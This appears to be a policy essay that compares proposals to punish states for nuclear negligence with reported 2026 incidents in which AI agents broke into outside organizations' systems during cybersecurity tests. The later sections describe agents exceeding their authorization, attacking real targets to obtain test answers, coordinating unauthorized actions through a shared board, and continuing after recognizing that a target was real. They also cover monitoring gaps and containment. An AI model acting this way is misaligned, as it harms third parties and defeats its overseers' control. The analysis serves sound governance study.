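Other industries have tried to separate learning from blame. Bourrier describes voluntary error reporting as a standard way to manage risk in hazardous industries. Barkett and colleagues recommend the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. They contrast it with the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis and the regulator's managers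 overruled engineers who raised concerns.

A state cannot publish full accounts of its nuclear weapons accidents, because they might show an enemy how to disable the weapons. Inspectors with security clearances can provide some outside scrutiny if they report to somebody outside the command they inspect. A foreign government has no such access, so it can threaten a state after an accident but usually cannot tell whether the state fixed the procedure, fired the operator or classified the report.

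## Proposals to punish states for nuclear negligence

A threat of punishment might influence how much governments spend on guards, locks and record-keeping, even though nobody chooses to have an accident. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several American writers used this reasoning to propose threatening states whose poor security let terrorists obtain a nuclear weapon or the material for one.

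Terrorists would have to get the material for a nuclear bomb from a state, because generally only states can make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* (Decker 2011) put world stocks at about 1,600 tons of highly enriched uranium and 500 tons of plutonium.

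### The case for threatening the owner

Anders Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine" in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005). He argued that after a nuclear attack, the terrorists might be out of reach, but the United States could still retaliate against the state that had failed to guard the material, and should do so if investigators could trace the material to it. He compared this to the rule in American law that makes a person liable for entrusting a gun or a car to someone he knows to be incompetent, such as a child. The comparison is loose, because a government whose material is stolen has not entrusted it to anyone. It is more like an owner who leaves a loaded gun in an unlocked car.

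Robert Gallucci, who had led the American side in the 1994 nuclear negotiations with North Korea, reached a similar position by ruling out the alternatives. In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Gallucci (2006) argued that threats would not work on terrorists and that destroying them before they acted was risky and often impractical. He suggested "expanded deterrence", which would threaten states that leaked weapons or material by accident as well as those that supplied them on purpose. Threatening deliberate suppliers is ordinary deterrence, so the controversy is about threatening states over accidental leaks.

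Michael Levi, a physicist at the Council on Foreign Relations, opposed most of these proposals. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008), he argued that the United States should rule out retaliation against careless states, except North Korea, whose leaders might sell a bomb if they did not fear the consequences. He would hold North Korea responsible for thefts as well as sales, because nobody could reliably tell them apart and its leaders could otherwise sell a bomb and claim it was stolen.

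Debra Decker, a researcher at Harvard, wanted something closer to a legal system, in which states would agree in advance on how to judge guilt and on the penalty for each offense. Her judges would consider what the state did, what harm followed and what the state intended. Intent is the difficult part to judge in an accident, and she proposed treating a failure to meet agreed security standards as willful negligence. Robert Litwak, a former White House official, preferred a vague threat. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), he hoped that fear of an unspecified punishment would lead states to guard their material better, without committing the United States to attack anyone.

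| | Triggering event | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Corr | A terrorist nuclear attack with material that a state failed to secure | Retaliation against that state |
| Gallucci | A deliberate transfer or accidental leak to terrorists | Retaliation against the source |
| Levi | A terrorist plot with North Korean material, whether or not its leaders approved | Conventional strikes after an explosion, and less if North Korea helps to stop the plot |
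| Decker | Smuggling or detonation of a state's material | A range agreed in advance, including reparations and sanctions |
| Litwak | Any act that "supports or enables" terrorists seeking a weapon | Deliberately unspecified, except that a North Korean sale could bring a non-nuclear war to remove the regime |

### How far the United States went

In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. Litwak points out that this was hard to enforce. Within months, American officials had evidence that North Korea had supplied Syria with a reactor. The Bush administration did not respond with force, and Israel bombed the site instead.

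In 2007, then-Senator Joe Biden wanted to extend accountability to any country "willfully neglecting its responsibility" to secure its nuclear weapons and material. An article from FPRI (2007), a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, recommended a broad and deliberately ambiguous policy because it was uncertain whether an attack could be traced to its source.

The government adopted a similar policy in February 2008, when Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, announced that the United States would hold any state or group fully accountable for "supporting or enabling" terrorist efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. Levi noted that the threat now applied to every country and seemed to cover accidental losses. Levi also noted that Hadley had mentioned "overwhelming force" in the same passage, a phrase that often hints at nuclear weapons. Eureka Street's *The nuclear terror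 of Bush 'negligence' policy* (2008) went further, suggesting that the United States might now strike Russia or Pakistan with nuclear weapons over stolen material.

Hadley's statement does not support a claim that strong. The Obama administration repeated the policy in its 2010 review of nuclear forces. Its examples of enabling terrorists were all forms of help: facilitating, financing, and providing expertise or safe haven. Guarding a storehouse badly might also count as "enabling", but neither administration said so. The United States therefore did not adopt a negligence doctrine, though the policy's wording left room for one.

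The subject later lost much of its urgency. AEI's *To Deter and Assure* argues that the 2010 review was wrong to rank nuclear terrorism as the most immediate danger. Global Security Review's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition* argues that deterrence is holding without such explicit threats, but concedes that terrorist groups may never have seriously tried to build a bomb. If so, the lack of an attack is poor evidence that any of these policies works.

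### Tracing the material

All these threats depend on nuclear forensics, the science of tracing nuclear material to its source. Uranium and plutonium contain a mixture of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights) and traces of impurities from the plants that processed them. Investigators who seize smuggled material can measure both, estimate its age, and look for a match among samples of known origin. In 2011 police caught a Moldovan lawyer trying to sell highly enriched uranium, and forensic analysis showed it very likely came from Russia.

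An explosion makes the work harder because it splits some atoms and turns others into new isotopes. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) describes how physicists would work backward from the debris. The best evidence comes from the actinides, heavy elements that include uranium and plutonium. Physicists know how an explosion transforms these elements, so they can infer what went into the bomb and something about its design. Researchers were also exploring a faster method that would measure radiation from the plume within a day or two.

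The main weakness of nuclear forensics is the incomplete collection of samples, since investigators can match material only to sources they have on file. Decker cites a 2009 estimate by the analyst Cristina Hansell that fissile material could be traced to a country with 60 to 75 percent likelihood. If a president relied on forensics alone, retaliation might hit the wrong country 25 to 40 percent of the time. Intelligence and police work should improve those odds, but the evidence would also have to convince other governments, which would remember the American case for invading Iraq in 2003.

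Even a perfect match would identify only the reactor or plant that made the material, and the thief might have taken it years later from another country that had bought it. Levi adds that a match would not reveal whether a government had approved the transfer. It also would not show how well the site was guarded, which is essential to judging negligence because thieves can sometimes rob a careful owner.

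Levi had once been more hopeful. His earlier Brookings article, *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, argued that exposing the links between terrorists and their suppliers could largely restore deterrence. In 2008 he still wanted the United States to improve its forensics, and to advertise them by tracing even small amounts of smuggled material and publishing the results. But he warned against overselling them, because Americans who believed their government could always find the culprit would press a president to retaliate before the evidence was in.

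### How much care a penalty could buy

A simple model shows when a penalty would make a government more careful. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a state spends x on care, and the chance that terrorists steal its material and use it is k/x, so doubling care halves the risk. If that happens, the state suffers a loss L of its own, for example because the bomb goes off in its capital. It also faces a penalty F from abroad, which it expects with probability b. Its total expected cost is

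x + (k/x)(L + bF)

The state does best where one more unit of care saves exactly as much as it costs, which is at

x = √(k(L + bF))

Let k be 0.001 and bF be 100, for instance a penalty of 1,000 with a 10 percent chance of being imposed.

| State's own loss L | Care without penalty | Care with penalty | Risk without penalty | Risk with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.105% | 0.100% |
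| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A state with little to lose becomes more than three times as careful, and its risk falls by 70 percent, while a state with a lot to lose becomes only about 5 percent more careful.

Levi's argument depends on putting Russia and Pakistan in the first group. Both faced terrorist threats at home, and he thought a nuclear attack on Moscow or Islamabad would hurt them far more than anything the United States might do after an attack on Washington. He granted that Georgia and Kazakhstan had vulnerable nuclear material and no similar threat at home, but those governments were already cooperating with the United States.

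This argument depends on where leaders expect a stolen bomb to go off. Suppose a state's loss from an explosion at home would be 9,000. If 1 stolen bomb in 10 would explode there, L is 900 and the penalty hardly matters. If only 1 in 1,000 would, L is 9 and the penalty matters a great deal. Global Security Review agrees with Levi, arguing that the most likely target is close to where the material went missing. Supporters of a negligence doctrine would have to believe that a government can expect its stolen material to be used in another country.

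Leaders may also underestimate the risk of theft, and therefore their chance of being punished for it. If they think k is a hundredth of its true value, they will spend a tenth of what they would if they knew the true value, with or without a penalty. The penalty still raises care by 5 percent or threefold, but from a much lower base.

In the model, the state faces the penalty however careful it was. This resembles the strict liability that Decker borrows from civilian nuclear law, under which a power plant's operator pays for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who wrote the foreword to her paper, favored a different rule. States that met a "gold standard" of security, and let others see that they did, would be less culpable if thieves robbed them anyway.

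A standard like that can produce more care than strict liability. Suppose it requires care of 1.2 and exempts any state that meets it from the penalty. For the state with L at 900, the total cost of complying is 1.2 + 0.9/1.2 = 1.95, while its lowest possible cost if it ignores the standard is 2.00. It therefore complies, and its care rises by 26 percent, compared with 5 percent under strict liability. But someone has to verify compliance. In 2011 the only binding treaty on protecting nuclear material covered peaceful material in international transport, and too few states had accepted an amendment extending it to domestic sites.

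The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker and assumes that every government can afford the care it wants. Some cannot, and paying them may be cheaper than threatening them. By Corr's own figures, American public and private donors spent about $7.5 million to get rid of enough Yugoslav uranium for one simple bomb. Most importantly, the model assumes that a state cannot hide a theft.

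### Threats that are hard to believe

Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, and Levi found it implausible that the United States would attack it because thieves had robbed a Russian laboratory. In the model, this means that b, the chance of the penalty, is close to zero. If b drops from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected penalty, bF, falls to 1, and even the state with little to lose becomes only 5 percent more careful.

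A 2008 essay from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research center, answered that people readily believe a country's threats to avenge an attack on itself. The policy would allow the United States to retaliate harshly without requiring it to, so other states would only need to fear that it might. The essay's example was a reported American threat, delivered by Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage, to bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age". Pakistan's leaders quickly gave way. But Armitage's threat was meant to secure Pakistan's cooperation, which its leaders could grant at once. To avoid punishment for negligence, a government would have to prevent a theft that it may not see coming. The United States would also have to carry out the threat years later, against a state whose help it might badly need.

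The case of A. Q. Khan, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, suggests what would happen then. Khan sold technology for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. British and American intelligence exposed his network by early 2004. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, denied that officials had been involved, and pardoned Khan. Pakistan had been either careless or complicit, but Litwak writes that the Bush administration evidently decided not to impose sanctions, because it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism and hoped to learn what Khan had sold. No bomb had gone off, however, and an attack on an American city would have created far more pressure to punish someone.

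Threats of milder penalties are easier to believe. Decker's list includes reparations, trade sanctions, a tax on fissile material, compulsory insurance that would cost more for badly guarded stocks, and a block on arms purchases. Levi objected that such penalties are also much weaker. But in the model, the strength of a threat is the penalty multiplied by its probability. If a military strike would do 10,000 units of damage to a state, but the state thinks it has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the expected damage is 10. If sanctions would do 200 units of damage and have an even chance of happening, the expected damage is 100. Graded penalties therefore answer the objection about credibility well, at least where the penalized state is not too important to sanction.

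### Hidden thefts and refused help

Levi's most damaging objection is that threatening to punish a government for losing nuclear material discourages it from reporting the loss. Other countries could help find the material before anyone built a bomb, but telling them would destroy the government's best hope of avoiding punishment, which is that nobody ever traces the material. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement avoided this problem because it included no penalties.

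Concealment can undo the gains from punishment in the model. Suppose terrorists explode a bomb after 10 percent of the thefts that a government reports and 20 percent of those it hides. If the government reports 80 percent of thefts, 12 percent of all thefts end in an explosion. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to 40 percent, that share rises to 16 percent. In the state with a lot to lose, thefts fall by only 5 percent, so explosions become about a quarter more likely. In the state with little to lose, thefts fall by 70 percent, so explosions become about 60 percent less likely even with the extra concealment.

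Leniency for governments that report missing nuclear material could make them less likely to hide the loss. Levi wanted the United States to promise them no consequences and to get its allies to promise the same, because Russia might still keep quiet if it feared punishment by France. Decker would reduce penalties for states that cooperate, reward informants and protect whistleblowers. But if a state can always escape punishment by reporting, the threat gives it no added reason to guard its material. Partial leniency would preserve some incentive to guard material, but also some incentive to hide losses.

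Levi considered penalizing states only for failing to report, but rejected the idea because, as with accidents, it is hard to prove what officials knew. He also thought that any threat would make Pakistan less willing to open its sites or to help after an attack, when investigators would be racing to find a second bomb. He worried less about concealment by North Korea, because American investigators probably knew its material well enough to trace it and its leaders would therefore gain little by staying silent.

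Threats can also discourage cooperation long before a theft. Foreign experts who help secure a storage site may learn enough about the material to identify it later, so a state that fears punishment has a reason to keep them out. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued in the Nonproliferation Review (2005) that American and Russian work on nuclear security was most successful when officials set the goals and scientists built trust with their counterparts. Yet Litwak also quotes her in support of deterrence, because she found it hard to imagine Pakistan ignoring another Khan if it expected that investigators would trace the material and that its own people would suffer.

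Pakistan's experience mostly supports Levi. After 2001 the United States dropped its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan and spent about $100 million on equipment and training to protect the country's arsenal, but Pakistan never let American experts into its nuclear sites. Some Pakistani officials saw the United States as a greater danger to the arsenal than terrorists. Partly to prevent a seizure, Pakistan moved warheads around by road, where thieves with inside knowledge might find them easier to steal. Distrust grew after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 without telling the Pakistani government. Pakistan's leaders then demanded a written promise that the United States would never send a similar mission for the weapons.

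These fears were about losing the arsenal, not about being punished for guarding it badly, so the case is only indirect evidence. But it does show a government accepting a higher risk of theft to protect itself from a foreign power.

Cooperation has had limited success too. Litwak credits four international summits between 2010 and 2016 with removing about 3,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 100 bombs. That was about 0.2 percent of the world stock Decker reported. The summits dealt only with civilian material, and Russia boycotted the last one. Litwak concludes that the tension between threatening states and working with them "can be managed but not resolved".

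### Who would suffer

A government decides how well to guard its uranium, but retaliation would fall largely on people who had no say in that decision. The Hoover essay was unusually explicit about this, listing infrastructure, housing and food supplies as legitimate targets. It also allowed for much milder measures, and the punishment was meant for those who had helped terrorists or been grossly negligent, but the effects of attacking a city's food supply cannot be confined to those people.

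Levi would limit strikes on North Korea to military and industrial targets and leave the regime in place. He had a practical reason as well as a moral one, since leaders who expect to lose power anyway have no incentive to help recover a second bomb. Patrick Morgan, a deterrence theorist, objected specifically to nuclear retaliation, arguing in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* (2011) that answering a terrorist bomb with another nuclear weapon would further damage the norm against using them. He preferred punishment through a shared legal system to punishment by individual states.

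Decker's financial penalties would kill nobody directly, but ordinary taxpayers would still pay most of the reparations. She therefore suggested freezing the personal accounts of the leaders responsible for the material. Freezing their accounts comes closest to punishing the people who made the choice, but it also gives them a personal reason to hide a theft.

*Mutually Assured Support* (Fischhoff, Atran and Sageman, 2008) proposes that states promise to help one another instead of threatening punishment. Fischhoff and his colleagues feared that a president under pressure to act might cause enormous harm without deterring anyone. Under their proposal, every member would mobilize fully to help a country that terrorists had attacked, and would have to make preparations that also reduced the threat.

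### Penalties before anything goes missing

Levi still wanted states to answer for bad security, and suggested that the United States make sales of sensitive nuclear technology to Russia depend on high security standards and attach similar conditions to arms sales to Pakistan. These conditions penalize poor security rather than a theft. A government that discovers a loss can then report it without adding to its punishment, and officials face the penalty for poor security now, even if they think a theft will never happen.

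These proposals are hard to apply because someone has to see a state's nuclear security to judge it. Pakistan regards access to its weapons sites as a "red line", and the United States itself refused to help improve security at operational Russian weapons sites because those sites could be used to attack it.

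## AI systems that cross a line no government chose to cross

In July 2026, two American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Nobody at either company had ordered the break-ins, and no government was involved. Outsiders can seldom judge how well a state guards its nuclear material, but because of these disclosures they know more about how the two companies guard their AI systems.

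These intrusions are the best evidence so far of how an AI system might cross a line that states have agreed on. They did not cross such a line, because states have not agreed to prohibit intrusions like these by AI systems.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reports that on July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue at first assumed that a leading AI lab was behind the attack because it was so sophisticated. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

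OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards removed to see their full ability. The agents being tested ran on its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. They broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Many of the agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found those answers.

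OpenAI had missed a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents could read them. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service and let the tests resume, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened within days.

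OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, the instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

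The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its written reasoning that its target was real, and attacked anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. The newest model, a research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

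OpenAI also reviewed its past runs and found that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, kept for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

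| Victim | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer notified the victim | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27 | Anthropic |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | OpenAI |

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about a break-in it had already documented, longer than the two days India took to explain its stray missile to Pakistan.

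### How governments responded

Since August 2, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission enforce rules for general-purpose models, and developers of the most advanced ones must address risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

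On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission is more cautious in public, saying it has only asked for information and is assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

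The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and testing, and both companies were testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

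Under the official's rule, whether a company can be fined depends partly on luck. Two developers could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose agent escaped and did damage in Europe could be fined. That resembles the strict liability that Decker borrowed from civilian nuclear law. But Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment, and such a case would depend on how careful the companies had been.

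In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Australia's first response was mild. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice on the opportunities and risks of AI agents that described the Hugging Face break-in as part of "testing conducted by OpenAI". An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*,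 2026).

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an official inquiry. Its report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate and called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognize an incident like this one. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one of them could lead to a "failure to prevent" offense, which would presumably hold a company responsible for harm that it did not order but should have stopped.

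### Where the nuclear categories fail

Like accidental detonations, the break-ins were something nobody in charge wanted. But an accidental detonation results from equipment failure or human error, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out the break-ins competently. They picked their own targets, divided up the work and tried another approach when one failed.

Unauthorized use is a closer match for the Hugging Face case. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and carried on. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, then treated the post as permission. Sandia's engineers wanted coded locks to prevent roughly this kind of situation, in which crew members approve each other's bad idea without an order from anyone with authority. Some agents refused to take part, as some officers would.

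The comparison with unauthorized use is still imperfect, because unauthorized use requires a person, whom the military can threaten with a court-martial. It is also harder to say what the agents lacked authority to do, because OpenAI had told them to attack something. They were more like a crew that is ordered to hit a practice target and chooses a different one because it seems easier.

Anthropic's case reverses the 1979 NORAD false alarm, in which displays showed a simulated attack as real. In 2026, Claude mistook real companies for parts of a simulation. NORAD's officers could check their displays against radars and satellites, but the models had only incorrect instructions and whatever clues they came across, and Mythos 5 misread those clues.

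None of the incidents came close to causing an accidental war, but a government that found a foreign AI agent in its systems might one day react as if another state had sent it.

An AI crossing therefore combines features that the nuclear categories separate. The system selects the forbidden action, as a rogue officer would, but there may be no person who disobeyed. Threatening a state or a company cannot directly influence the agent's choice. The agents did respond to a kind of incentive, since they went to great lengths for a score. OpenAI is now changing its training so that agents earn credit for stopping when a task is impossible, which is closer to drilling a crew than to deterring one. But if training penalizes only the violations that somebody catches, it may teach a model to hide them, much as harsh commanders teach crews to stop reporting near-misses.

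### What made nuclear locks workable

A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody arms it, so a permissive action link only has to keep it inert. The AI counterpart is a model that is not running. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which made it about as safe as a locked bomb. But a locked bomb still deters attacks, whereas a model is useful only while it is running and choosing what to do, so developers can't keep it locked until the rare day when they need it. A running model might also look for a way around its restrictions, which a bomb can't do.

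AI safeguards therefore have to work while the system is active, and they reduce risk without eliminating it. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. But developers run so many tests that a break-in could still happen.

Anthropic counted six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That is close to the chance of a nuclear explosion that the Pentagon accepted for its earliest sealed-pit weapons, between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 per accident, though the possible harm is very different. But the official list has only 32 American nuclear accidents in three decades. Even at 1 in 20,000, the chance that any of them would have caused a nuclear explosion was about 0.16 percent. If safeguards cut Anthropic's rate by a factor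 of 100, to about 1 in 2.35 million, a billion such runs would still produce around 425 break-ins. Most AI runs are much less risky than a hacking test, but OpenAI's review covered billions of runs.

Nuclear weapons had very few owners, all of them states, and Kennedy could order locks for every American weapon in NATO by signing a memorandum. The most capable AI models also have few owners, but these are companies, and a regulator in Brussels has to argue about whether its law covers a test that an American company ran. The number of owners won't stay small for long at any given level of capability. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities its agents used. Anyone can run an open model without its safeguards.

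Some writers want to limit the number of owners by controlling advanced computer chips, as governments control uranium and plutonium. That might slow the spread of new models, but it would not recover a model that somebody had already published.

Physical custody is an even weaker safeguard for AI. A warhead is in one place, where guards can watch it and inspectors can count it. Even in the Minot error of 2007, the Air Force recovered all six warheads it had lost track of. A trained model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone stole a model in these incidents, and Anthropic found that no Claude model had copied itself out. But keeping the model files secure did not contain the agents' actions. Anthropic's arrangement with Irregular, its outside tester, also resembles the one for American warheads in Europe, where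 one party was responsible for the weapons and another handled them from day to day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was not sealed.

An AI agent is easier to control than a missile in one respect, because its developer can stop it partway. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An intercontinental missile's flight takes about as long, but deciding whether to pause a test is far easier than deciding whether to launch missiles, since acting on a false alarm would waste some computing time rather than start a war.

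Nuclear failures were also hard to miss. Even a bomb that fell from a plane without exploding could leave a crater. But the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems, and Services Australia found out from an email. The Commission's independent scientific panel, which met in October to discuss such incidents, worried that many more go unreported.

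Governments that report a nuclear accident do so largely because they fear that the adversary will misread it. A developer has no such fear if the victim has noticed nothing, so a purely self-interested company would often keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed. They may have feared leaks, wanted to be seen as responsible or thought it was right. Their disclosures are poor evidence of how other companies behave, because incidents that a company keeps quiet about may never become known.

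Inside the company, though, an AI failure can be easier to reconstruct than a nuclear one. Anthropic could read what its models had written as they worked, while the investigators of the rigged Minuteman missiles in 1962 had no comparable record.

### For and against the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison rests partly on obvious similarities. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses, both might do harm on the scale of a whole society, and rival powers compete over both.

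Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and nobody knows how quickly it will develop. Most of these objections are correct, and the summer's incidents illustrate several of them.

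Hatz answers that the nuclear analogy can be useful without being close. He says it gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and risk. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. And when a nuclear policy would fail for AI, finding out why is instructive. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the analogy nearly impossible to refute, because good and bad matches both count in its favor. A better question is which parts of the nuclear record apply to AI.

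The hardware that guards against unauthorized nuclear use mostly doesn't carry over to AI. Ding's doubts about sharing complex nuclear locks with rivals would also apply to "permissive action links for AI". A more basic problem is that nobody has a device that blocks unauthorized actions by a running agent the way a permissive action link blocks unauthorized use of a bomb.

The record of how organizations fail applies to AI much better. OpenAI's agents crossed from a test into live systems, as NORAD's test data had in 1979, and both organizations responded by separating their tests more thoroughly. The warning from late May did not reach the people who needed it in July, the kind of failure Sagan looked for in Strategic Air Command's files. Sandia argued that safer weapons could stay at higher readiness. Similarly, Hatz cites a model by Stafford and others (2022) in which spending on AI safety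 can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

The Commission's comparison with an escaped virus is also useful, because a virus, like an agent, is active by nature, so laboratories rely on containment rather than on a lock inside the virus. But unlike a virus, an agent may plan its way past a barrier, and it can be stopped by shutting down its computers, as long as nobody else is running a copy. Since neither the virus comparison nor the nuclear one covers everything, a regulator could sensibly borrow laboratory rules for containment and nuclear experience for dealing with rival states.

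### Choices that a threat can still influence

No threat could have reached OpenAI's agents, but people made decisions before and after the break-ins, and those people can worry about penalties.

One decision was to run the tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had a good reason to remove some of them, since it could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to attack. That reason did not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous behavior, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

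A fine could change a decision like that, within limits. Suppose a company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for a serious escape. Monitoring every test would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an escape from 5 percent to 1 percent. An escape would cost the company $400 million in delays and lost business, so without a fine, monitoring would save an average of 4 percent of that, or $16 million a year, which is less than it costs. If there were an even chance that the full fine would survive in court, monitoring would save another $12 million on average and become worthwhile. These figures are made up, but they show why the dispute over the research exemption matters. If the courts were certain to reject the fine, monitoring would again cost more than it saved.

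A penalty adds little if the company already has a lot to lose, as with states that guard uranium. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after the incident, at what it called significant cost. If its managers had foreseen that, they would probably have paid for the monitoring without the threat of a fine. More likely, they thought an escape was improbable, which would also have weakened the effect of a fine.

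The company's second decision is whether to tell anyone. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Levi thought concealment by states was too hard to prove, but it may be easier to prove with AI companies because they keep records. For example, the Australian documents give the date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident.

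A company can avoid a penalty for concealing incidents by not looking for them. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search old records. If it had not, it could have truthfully said it knew of none. The penalty would need to come with a duty to search records, and perhaps some leniency for incidents a company finds this way.

The third decision belongs to the victim, if the victim is a state. Australia is an American ally, the harm was small, and the company explained what had happened. Suppose instead that a defense ministry finds an unknown agent in its network during a crisis, and nobody admits to owning it for five days, as happened with Hugging Face. Schelling's rule for ambiguous alarms usually favors waiting here, even if leaders strongly suspect a rival government, because a country rarely loses much by taking a week to respond to a computer intrusion.

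That changes if the agent is found in a missile warning system, because leaders may then fear that they will soon be unable to detect an attack. The 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to report interference with warning systems, whether a spy or a stray AI agent caused it, but it binds no other country.

But if victims always excuse attacks that no government ordered, a government can order an attack and blame its software. Levi worried that North Korea would use a similar excuse. A state might reasonably hold back from retaliation and still insist on compensation and on access to the agent's records, which a government would find awkward to provide if it had ordered the attack.

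### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The most prominent proposal to apply deterrence to AI aims instead to discourage states from trying to dominate their rivals by building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Hatz summarizes it, each major power's essential AI infrastructure would be open to attack by the others, so a state that made such an attempt would have to expect them to sabotage the project.

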